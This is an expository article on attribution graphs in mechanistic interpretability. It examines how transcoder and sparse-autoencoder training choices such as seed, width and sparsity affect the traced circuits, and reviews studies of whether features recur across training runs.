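# Sensitivity of attribution graphs to transcoder training choices

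## What an attribution graph is and where transcoder training enters it

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a language model takes to produce one output for one prompt. Its nodes represent the words of the prompt, patterns active inside the model, and candidate next words. Its edges are arrows, each labelled with how much one node raises or lowers another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain neural networks through their internal workings, use these graphs to study how a model adds two numbers, recalls a fact or refuses a request. They call the part of a graph that accounts for a behaviour a circuit.

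Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed the current form of the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). In one of their examples, a small 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contains units that respond to "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". These feed units that promote the letters D, A and G in the right positions, and those units feed others that promote "DAG" as a whole.

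Those units belong to a transcoder, a second network that researchers train separately to imitate parts of the 18-layer model. Training the transcoder again with a different random start or different settings yields different units, and the graph for the same prompt may then look different. So it is an open question whether a traced circuit is a property of the model or of the transcoder. For example, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced how the Qwen-3 models choose between "is" and "are" after sentences such as "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away." Units for the number 1 turned up more often than units for other numbers. The paper leaves open whether the models treat low numbers specially or the transcoders missed the units for higher ones.

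### Residual stream, MLP layers and neurons

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at a token position is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice: attention brings in information from earlier positions, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) computes something from the vector at that position alone. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the stream as it reaches the MLP, the stream afterwards is

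$$\mathbf{x} + \text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}).$$

Attention and MLPs only add to the stream, so at any depth it is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers added. We can therefore ask how much each earlier contribution matters to a later step. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

An MLP consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the MLP's input, applies a nonlinear function, and uses the result to scale a fixed vector that it adds to the MLP's output. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a graph with neurons as its nodes would be hard to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

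### The transcoder

A transcoder replaces the neurons of an MLP with a much larger number of features, only a few of which are active on any token. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes it as a wide MLP with one hidden layer, trained to reproduce the original MLP's output given the same input. Each feature has an encoder vector, which detects something in the input, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the output in proportion to its activation. The features learned in one training run form a dictionary, and the number of features is the dictionary's width. The Qwen-3 transcoders just mentioned have 163,840 features in every layer.

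In a per-layer transcoder (PLT), each feature writes only to the MLP output of its own layer. With $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ for the MLP's input at layer $\ell$, $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ for the feature activations and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ for the predicted MLP output,

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = f\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}.$$

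The encoder vectors are the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$, the decoder vectors are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the $\mathbf{b}$ terms are constants. The activation function $f$ keeps most features at zero, and three versions are common. ReLU sets negative values to zero. JumpReLU sets everything below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. L0 is the average number of features active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser dictionary.

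A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has the same form as a transcoder but is trained to reconstruct its own input activations. An SAE therefore describes what a model represents at one point, while a transcoder describes a step from input to output. This difference matters here because much of what researchers know about retraining comes from SAEs.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for most of their graphs. Its features read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder vector for each:

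$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}.$$

All layers of a CLT are trained together because features from every earlier layer help predict a given MLP output. A CLT has as many encoder parameters as a set of PLTs with the same number of features, but about $L/2$ times as many decoder parameters in a model with $L$ layers.

Training minimises the sum of two terms. The first is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between predicted and true MLP outputs, and the second is a penalty on activity. In the version of Ameisen and colleagues,

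$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \left\lVert \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} - \mathbf{y}^{\ell} \right\rVert^{2} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\,\lVert \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right).$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Dunefsky and colleagues penalised the plain sum of activations, which grows without limit as a feature activates more strongly. The tanh function levels off at 1, so all strongly active features add about the same amount to the penalty, and the total is close to a count of active features. The constant $c$ sets how soon the function levels off. The factor $\lVert \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert$ is the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined into one, so writing to more layers increases the penalty. Without this factor, training could reduce the penalty without increasing sparsity,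 by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder vectors to match.

Neither term in the training loss measures any property of circuits. Ameisen and colleagues want sparse, interpretable edges and a replacement model that works by the same steps as the original, but they acknowledge that they do not train for either. Two dictionaries can have the same loss even if they divide the computation among their features in quite different ways.

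### Building the graph

The first step is to replace every MLP with the transcoder's prediction of its output, which produces the replacement model. It is an imperfect copy because each layer's errors feed into the next. Ameisen and colleagues found that with their largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, which had 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

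To describe the original model more closely, they then build a local replacement model for the single prompt under study. At every layer and token position, they add a constant equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction. Each constant becomes an error node in the graph. Error nodes influence later nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation.

Next they freeze the attention patterns and the denominators of the normalization steps at the values they took when the original model ran on the prompt. The attention patterns set how much each position draws on each earlier one, and the normalization denominators rescale the stream. With both held constant and the MLPs replaced, the only nonlinearity left is each feature's own activation function, whose input depends linearly on everything upstream. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph traces the information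 that attention moves but doesn't explain why the patterns took the values they did. A later update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability site, adds a way to break down attention as well.

The nodes are now in place: token embeddings, active features, error nodes, and output nodes for the likeliest next tokens (enough to cover 95% of the probability, and at most ten). The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is the source's activation times a virtual weight:

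$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell \to t}\; \mathbf{e}_t.$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell}$ is the decoder vector with which $s$ writes to layer $\ell$, and $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$. The matrix $J_{\ell \to t}$ sums the linear routes from where $s$ writes to where $t$ reads, either straight along the residual stream or through frozen attention. The weight is called "virtual" because no single parameter of the original model holds it. For a PLT the sum has one term, $\ell = \ell_s$. In the simplest case, both features are at the same token and the residual stream is the only route between them. Ignoring normalization, the edge is then given by the formula of Dunefsky and colleagues, which is the source's activation times the dot product of $\mathbf{d}_s$ and $\mathbf{e}_t$. For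 example, an activation of 4 and a dot product of 0.5 give an edge of 2. For an edge into an output node, the vector that reads off the token's logit replaces $\mathbf{e}_t$. For an edge from an embedding or error node, the embedding or error vector replaces the product of activation and decoder vector.

Apart from constant terms, the edges into a feature sum exactly to the input of its activation function. This sum is also the dot product of the encoder vector $\mathbf{e}_t$ with the original model's residual stream. Once $\mathbf{e}_t$ is given, the sum therefore depends only on the model, and the upstream part of the dictionary determines only how the sum is divided among features and error nodes. If two dictionaries shared a feature, it would fire equally strongly on a given prompt in both, but the two graphs could show different causes for its activation.

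### Why matching outputs cannot pick out a dictionary

On the prompt it was built for, the local replacement model reproduces every activation and logit of the original model. This match follows from the construction, so it is not strong evidence for the graph. The first MLP receives the same input as in the original. The transcoder's prediction plus the error node equals the true output by definition, so the next layer also receives the right input, and so on through the last layer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives the same reason, that the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture. Even a dictionary whose decoder vectors were all zero would produce an exact match, because its error nodes would hold the MLP outputs in full.

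Any two dictionaries therefore do equally well on this test, but they can behave differently after a change. If an experimenter suppresses a feature, later MLPs in the original model respond to the altered stream. In the replacement model, the error nodes keep their old values and the features respond according to their own encoders. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. They call the degree to which the two models respond alike mechanistic faithfulness, and they measure it with such perturbations because exact agreement on the prompt does not guarantee it.

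### Two scores, pruning and supernodes

Since error nodes can hide any amount of failure, Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph depends on them. They first take the absolute value of each edge weight and scale each node's inputs to sum to 1. The completeness score is the share of a node's input that comes from features or embeddings rather than error nodes, averaged over the graph with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. Every path traced back from the output ends at a token embedding or an error node, and the replacement score is the share of path strength that ends at an embedding.

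The replacement score is the stricter of the two. Suppose an output depends on a chain of two features, and the output and both features each receive 80% of their input from the previous node in the chain and 20% from error nodes. Completeness is then 0.8. Replacement is $0.8^3$, or about 0.51, because a path counts only if it avoids error nodes at all three steps. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) calls both scores measures of sufficiency and relies on interventions to test whether individual edge weights are accurate. A high score means features carry most of the influence in the graph, but it is not evidence that another dictionary with an equally high score would carry that influence through similar features.

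Pruning removes the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output, and at the usual settings it cuts the number of nodes about tenfold. A supernode is a group of features that a reader treats as one node because they play the same role on the prompt. In the acronym example, three features that all respond to "Digital" form a supernode, although they respond most strongly to it in different cases and contexts.

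### The choices an analyst inherits

Many people who draw these graphs never train a transcoder. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library whose users supply the names of a model and a repository of trained transcoders. Whoever trained those transcoders has already made choices that affect the edge formula. $J$ normally comes from the original model alone, but the activations, decoder vectors, encoder vectors and list of available nodes all depend on the transcoders.

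The random seed sets the starting values of the encoder and decoder vectors, and often the order of the training data. Changing it can change every $\mathbf{d}$ and $\mathbf{e}$ and, through the encoders, every $a_s$, but not the form of the equation.

Transcoder width determines how many features could serve as $s$ or $t$. A wider transcoder can include encoder vectors that respond to narrower patterns, so a different set of features may have a nonzero $a_s$ on the same prompt. It also usually reconstructs the MLP outputs better, which shortens the error vectors.

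Sparsity most directly affects $a_s$. A higher $\lambda$, or a smaller $k$ under TopK, leaves fewer features active on each token and therefore fewer edges. Whatever the remaining features fail to reconstruct goes into the error nodes. The actual sparsity can differ from the nominal setting. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), thresholds fixed after training left one dictionary with 289 active features per token, while another used its full budget of 360.

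Some transcoders have a skip connection, a learned linear map from the MLP's input directly to the predicted output, in addition to the features. The decoder vectors then need to account only for what this map misses. Because the map is linear, it can also be included in the routes that make up $J$, in which case even $J$ depends on how the transcoder was trained.

An edge from a per-layer transcoder (PLT) feature reflects what the feature writes at one layer, while an edge from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature sums what it writes at every layer before the target.

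Training data determines which patterns the encoder and decoder vectors must fit, and so which features are available for a given prompt and how large the error vectors are. Ameisen and colleagues used only pretraining text for the 18-layer model but mixed in finetuning data for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the larger model they studied. The amount of data also varies. Their largest Haiku dictionary was trained on about 16 billion tokens, whereas Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, trained a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B on 300 million tokens of web text.

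These choices often vary together, which complicates comparisons between existing dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues trained their larger dictionaries for longer, and for Haiku they also used a higher sparsity penalty for wider dictionaries, because the number of active features otherwise grew with width. A difference between a small and a large Haiku dictionary could therefore come from width, training length or the penalty.

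## Three views on what a traced circuit describes

If two dictionaries for the same model yield different graphs for the same prompt, both graphs may be incomplete pictures of the model, each showing parts that the other omits. Alternatively, each graph may describe only the replacement model it came from. A third possibility is that both dictionaries capture the same structure in the model but divide it into features differently. Researchers often draw on more than one of these views, but each leads to different expectations about retraining.

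### A partial picture of the model

Ameisen and colleagues use attribution graphs to generate hypotheses, such as "feature A activates feature B, which makes token X more likely". To test one, they change A in the original model and measure the effect on B and X. On this view, features correspond to real parts of the model's computation, and the dictionary determines how many parts appear in the graph and how finely the graph divides them. Error nodes mark what is missing. Some of this is missing because no dictionary so far has been large enough to hold a feature for every concept the model represents.

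Some of these checks are quite specific. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit of the answer and others for its approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. It kept the correct tens digit and gave the last digit of 9 + 9. An arbitrary feature of the dictionary would be unlikely to change one digit and spare the other. The match was imperfect, however. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91 instead of the 92 expected by the same reasoning.

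They also ran a broader test on 20 prompts. They ablated every feature in each graph, which means setting its activation to zero, and recorded how the later features changed. To predict these changes, they used a measure of influence that includes indirect paths. If $A$ is the matrix of edge weights, scaled as for the completeness and replacement scores, then influence is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots,$$

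where $A^n$ covers all paths of $n$ edges. The Spearman correlation between influence and the relative change in the later feature's activation was 0.72. (Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree, with 1 for perfect agreement.) Influence also predicted how much an ablation changed the model's output better than direct edges or activations did.

The 0.72 is good but limited evidence that the graphs pick out connections that matter. The test used absolute values, so a graph that showed excitation as inhibition would have scored just as well. It also kept attention patterns frozen. Some of the agreement follows from the method. If experimenters remove a source feature's contribution and hold the intervening MLP outputs fixed, the target feature's input must fall by the weight of the edge, even if the source wrote a randomly chosen vector. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that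 experiments "nearly" force direct edges to pass, and regard the knock-on effects, from A through B to C and the output, as the real test.

For those effects, they made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular). The normalized squared error was about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably in later layers. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse, which is some evidence against the idea that a dictionary only sets the resolution. If it did, a larger dictionary should bring the two models closer together.

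### A description of the replacement model

The more sceptical view starts from the fact that transcoders are trained to match a model's outputs, not its steps. Two programs can multiply correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, so comparing their answers won't distinguish them. Similarly, in one small hand-built network, a CLT reproduced the output of a two-step circuit in a single step. If many transcoders fit a model equally well, a graph from one of them is only one possible account of how the model computes its outputs.

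*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) provides the main evidence that dictionaries do not converge on one set of features. The paper defines a set of units as canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Earlier researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find such a set.

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one for the same activations, a method called stitching. If reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, so the new feature should replace the features that overlap with it rather than be added to them. They applied the method to eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and to two for Gemma 2 2B.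 Larger SAEs contained both kinds of feature. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close match in the SAE half its size. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar features in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it.

A meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder vectors of another SAE, can test whether features are atomic. One trained on an SAE with 49,152 features described each vector as a combination of about four out of 2,304 meta-features. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few other things. A language model given only the descriptions of a feature's meta-features picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-features also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar width. Many features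 in a large SAE are therefore, at least in part, combinations of features that a small SAE represents separately.

The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features, one for each colour and shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can use nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Both reconstruct the activations equally well, but the larger dictionary is twice as sparse, so training favours it. If these dictionaries were transcoders, the smaller one's graph would show "blue" and "square" contributing separately to the output, while the larger one's would show a single "blue square" node. If the model really handles colour and shape separately, the larger transcoder's graph would not show this.

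The stitching results also fit the partial-picture view, since a small dictionary would miss things. Combined features are a greater problem for that view because they change the description without adding information. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so the large SAE's features are not just combinations of simpler ones. The experiments also used SAEs rather than transcoders, varied width but not seed, and did not include any graphs. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

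### Structure that persists when features do not

Dictionaries could differ in their features but still have something else in common. The most concrete candidate is the model's own neurons, which do not depend on any dictionary. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that most transcoder features that recur reliably across seeds closely match a single neuron.

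A traced circuit might instead describe a subspace, the set of all vectors that can be built from a given group of directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 activations from different random starts. Some features almost never reappeared in other runs, but the main directions they spanned in one run approximated those in other runs well. These unstable features also occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, with an effective rank of about 59 to 65% of the activation space, compared with about 80%. That is still a large subspace, so agreement about it only loosely constrains any particular circuit.

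Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show how features could vary within a fixed subspace. They built the data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in unrelated directions and 20 lying in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The SAEs also recovered the plane, but a feature learned within it had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run and matched the true features poorly. Gerasimov and colleagues present this as one mechanism that could produce unstable features, and do not claim that it accounts for all of them in real models.

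*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect something similar in language models. Many concepts vary along more than one direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, activations for days of the week, ages, temperatures and colours lie on smooth curves or surfaces, and moving an activation from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday" changes the model's output gradually. A dictionary can represent such a curve with a few features that together span it, or with many features that each cover a short stretch. SAEs tend to mix the two. Bhalla and colleagues argue that different runs can be "equally valid" because there are many ways to divide up the same curve.

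Two dictionaries can represent a concept equally well but produce different edges in a graph. Suppose the concept is a position on a circle of radius 1. Dictionary A has four ReLU features pointing at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and dictionary B has the same four features turned by 45°. Both reconstruct every point exactly, with at most two features active, and if all points are equally common, both have the same average sparsity penalty. At 20°, the active features in A have activations of 0.94 and 0.34, while those in B have activations of 0.91 and 0.42. A later feature that reads the 0° direction, and is identical in both dictionaries, then receives one edge of 0.94 in A's graph and two edges, of 0.64 and 0.30, in B's. The total is the same, so grouping the circle's features into a supernode gives the same edge in both graphs.

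The right groups of features are hard to find in practice. Bhalla and colleagues look for features whose activations are strongly correlated or anticorrelated, and this recovered some known curves. But they consider the method unreliable because many SAE features respond to a mixture of things. Their account may also explain why interventions on single features often work badly, since changing one feature can push an activation off the curve instead of along it.

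### What each view predicts after retraining

| View | New seed, same settings | Wider dictionary | Conclusion about the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial picture of the model | Mostly the same features and paths, with gaps in different places | More detail and less error along the same main paths | Stable, after allowing for the level of detail |
| Description of the replacement model | Possibly different paths, even with equal scores | Possibly a different circuit, not just a finer one | May change |
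| Shared structure beneath the features | Different features, but the same neurons, subspaces or totals between groups | Groups contain more features, but their joint effects stay similar | Stable for groups, unreliable for single features |

Changing only the seed gives the clearest comparison because width and sparsity stay the same, so a change in resolution cannot easily explain a different graph. Someone who takes the graph to be a partial picture could still reply that each run misses different concepts. Stitching could test this by inserting an unmatched feature from one run into the other. If reconstruction improves, the second run had missed something, but if it gets worse, the second run had already represented the same information differently.

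The replacement-model view is harder to refute with retraining alone. Under this view, two dictionaries can give different graphs but don't have to, because the same training bias could lead both to the same mistaken graph. Deciding whether a circuit belongs to the model therefore takes more than one kind of test.

### Four tests of whether a circuit belongs to the model

A researcher can ask whether a circuit recurs after retraining, whether it predicts the effects of interventions, whether it matches a known ground truth, or whether another dictionary leads to the same final conclusion. These questions can have different answers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* similarly distinguishes six levels of claim about features, including that a method has recovered the right directions, that a substitute preserves the model's behaviour, and that an explanation predicts effects it was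 not fitted to. Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others.

Recurrence across training runs is neither necessary nor sufficient for a feature or circuit to be real. The same sparsity penalty favors combining "blue" and "square" in every run, so the combined feature could recur each time even if the model keeps them separate. The one-step circuit in the hand-built network could recur for a similar reason. The 20 features in the plane of Gerasimov and colleagues generated the data, so they were real, but the SAEs did not recover them individually. Checking for recurrence can still catch some errors. When the same researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features recurred, although automatic interpretability tests could still give them high scores.

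A circuit can also predict the effects of interventions without recurring across dictionaries. In the circle example, each dictionary correctly predicts how suppressing one of its own features affects the later feature, yet the two graphs have different edges. A successful intervention shows that changing a direction has the stated effect, but it does not show that the model uses that direction as a unit.

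Even two tests of interventions can disagree, because predicting a dictionary's response to an intervention is not the same as predicting the model's. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied graphs that connect TopK SAEs at neighbouring layers. Zeroing one feature changed which features the next SAE selected in 74 to 89% of cases, but the standard graph keeps the selection fixed. On one pair of SAEs for the small model Pythia-70M, updating the selection cut the median error in predicted feature activations from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. But predictions of the model's output on subject-verb agreement got worse. Features that enter or leave the selection jump in activation, and when Li converted these jumps back into model activations, the implied change was larger than the one that actually occurred in the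 model. This result comes from a single task and pair of SAEs, so it is unclear how common the conflict is.

Ground truth would settle many of these disputes, but researchers have it only for artificial data and for models built or trained to contain a known circuit. They can use these systems to prove that a type of error is possible, but not to measure how often it occurs in a large language model, where a dictionary has far more inputs to fit and shortcuts may be harder to learn.

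Users of attribution graphs often care most about agreement on the final conclusion, which can persist even when the features change substantially. In the addition case, earlier studies that started from neurons or from the geometry of number representations also found that models combine separate estimates of a sum's size and its final digits. This agreement is more persuasive than agreement between two seeds because the methods are less likely to share the same biases. But whether graphs agree depends on how precisely the conclusion is stated. The one-step circuit in the hand-built network shows correctly which inputs affect the output, but it has the wrong number of steps. Vague conclusions make agreement easier, so researchers should decide what would count as a different conclusion before they compare dictionaries.

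## Whether the same features return under a new random seed

The order of the features in a dictionary is arbitrary. Shuffling the rows of the encoder matrix and the columns of the decoder matrix in the same way doesn't change what the dictionary computes, although feature 12 may become feature 9,000. So researchers can't compare two training runs index by index. They have to decide which feature in one run, if any, corresponds to a given feature in the other, and how they match features affects how many seem to return.

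### Matching features between runs

Researchers usually compare features from two runs by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, encoder vectors or both. The Hungarian algorithm can then match the features one-to-one, pairing every feature in run A with a different feature in run B to maximize the sum of the cosines. A many-to-one search instead finds the most similar B feature for each A feature, even if several A features share a partner. The choice makes little difference in practice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found essentially the same share of recurring features either way, and the sets of features that Gerasimov and colleagues matched by the two methods overlapped by 98%.

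The threshold matters more. Both papers count two features as a match when their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 46°. This is far above chance, since the best of 16,384 random vectors in GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given feature. But two vectors with a cosine of 0.7 are far from identical, because projecting one onto the other keeps only $0.7^2$, or 49%, of its squared length.

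*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) shows that the count depends heavily on such a cutoff. It compares an SAE for Gemma 2 2B trained on 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. The encoder and decoder assignments picked the same partner for 83% of features, but only 29% also had both cosines above 0.7. With 5 million tokens instead of 50 million, the figures were 67% and 2%. A partner below the threshold may represent something different. In one moderately aligned pair, from another type of SAE, one feature responded to medical terms and the other to mathematical expressions and code. These runs differed in the amount of data, but they may have started from the same random values, since two of the three example pairs have the same index in both dictionaries. Partners would be harder to find with different seeds.

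Which vectors match also matters for attribution graphs, since a feature's outgoing edges depend on its decoder vector and its incoming edges on its encoder vector. Paulo and Belrose require both to match, but Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder vectors.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether matched features are interchangeable, using SAEs for two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature from the model's activations, separately removed its partner from another seed, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change. In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the partners. Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, but in one setting 208 of the 512 pairs above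 that threshold failed.

The reason is easier to see at the layer where the features write. There, the same error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the decoder vectors, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' activations across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall activation sizes. Suppose both features fire in exactly the same pattern, so that $\rho = 1$. With $c = 0.7$, the error is then at least 0.51, whatever the value of $r$. To get it down to 0.25, $c$ must be at least 0.87. When Li fitted a rule to predict which pairs would pass, the cutoff for the decoder cosine came out at 0.96. A match at 0.7 is therefore good evidence that two features are related, but weak evidence that one could replace the other in a circuit.

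### How many features return

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They matched features between SAEs once by encoder and once by decoder, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features. SAEs with about 33,000 features, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42%.

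Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a given run still had no match in any of the other eight, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the trend better than one that continues to zero. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could tell with 87% accuracy which passages activated it. The feature paired with it in another run had an alignment of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words.

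Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs for layer 7 of GPT-2, enough to estimate how often each individual feature returns. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token, and all of them saw the same billion tokens in the same order. They took one run as a reference and, for each of its features, counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a decoder vector whose cosine similarity to that feature's was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs.

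They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs (91 or more of the 95) and unstable if it reappears in at most 5% (4 or fewer). In one table, 52% of features are stable and 10% are unstable. Another table gives 45% and 8% for what appears to be the same setting, so these percentages are approximate. They vary between models and layers. At the same width, unstable features made up 22% of the dictionary at layer 4 of GPT-2, 3% at layer 10, and 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B.

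The 30% and the 0.75 are the same kind of quantity, because the average reappearance rate equals the share of one run's features that we would expect to find in a second run. But the two figures use different rules for a match. A feature whose decoder vector returns with a different encoder vector counts towards the 0.75 but not the 30%. The Llama SAEs are also eight times as wide, describe MLP outputs rather than the residual stream, and come from a much larger model. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider dictionaries and larger models, so width and model size probably explain some of the gap. We can't tell how much, because neither paper applies its rule to the other's SAEs.

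### What distinguishes stable features

Unstable features in GPT-2 fired less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. They also tended to respond to spelling rather than meaning. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model write a description of each feature and found the word "substring" in 39% of descriptions of unstable features but only 11% for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions of unstable features and 32% for stable ones. A typical unstable feature responded to "Tor" at the start of a word, while a typical stable one responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

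Unstable features also contributed less to the SAE's output. The researchers measured this by removing random sets of features from the reconstruction, taking out four unstable features for every stable one because the unstable features were less active. Removing even large numbers of unstable features changed the explained variance only slightly, and GPT-2's next-token predictions got only modestly worse when it used the altered reconstruction. Removing far fewer stable features did much more damage.

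The type of SAE and its sparsity affected stability as well. These are some of the results of Gerasimov and colleagues for GPT-2 layer 7, all with 16,384 features:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
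| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels at once. Among the TopK SAEs, allowing more active features improved reconstruction but made the dictionary less reproducible. The ReLU SAEs were the most stable but reconstructed less accurately. The denser JumpReLU SAE explained as much variance as the densest TopK SAE with about a third as many unstable features, so equally accurate SAEs can differ in stability. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that overlap between seeds fell as the number of active features rose, and that ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK ones.

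*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite ranking. On Pythia-160M, TopK and the closely related BatchTopK were the most consistent of seven SAE types, with TopK scoring about 0.80. The score is the average cosine over all one-to-one pairs, with no threshold. Rare features match poorly. In the TopK SAEs, the average cosine rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most frequent. The ReLU SAEs had many rare features, which lowered their average. Song and colleagues also chose the most consistent settings they could find for each type. It isn't settled which type is more reproducible, and the answer may depend on how heavily the score weights features that rarely fire.

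When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of the TopK dictionary fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share was still rising slowly at 10 billion tokens. Undertraining may therefore explain why some features return only in some runs, but it doesn't seem to explain the most unstable ones.

When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared across a wide range of thresholds. Recurrence therefore depends on what the model learned in training, not only on the text or the SAE training method.

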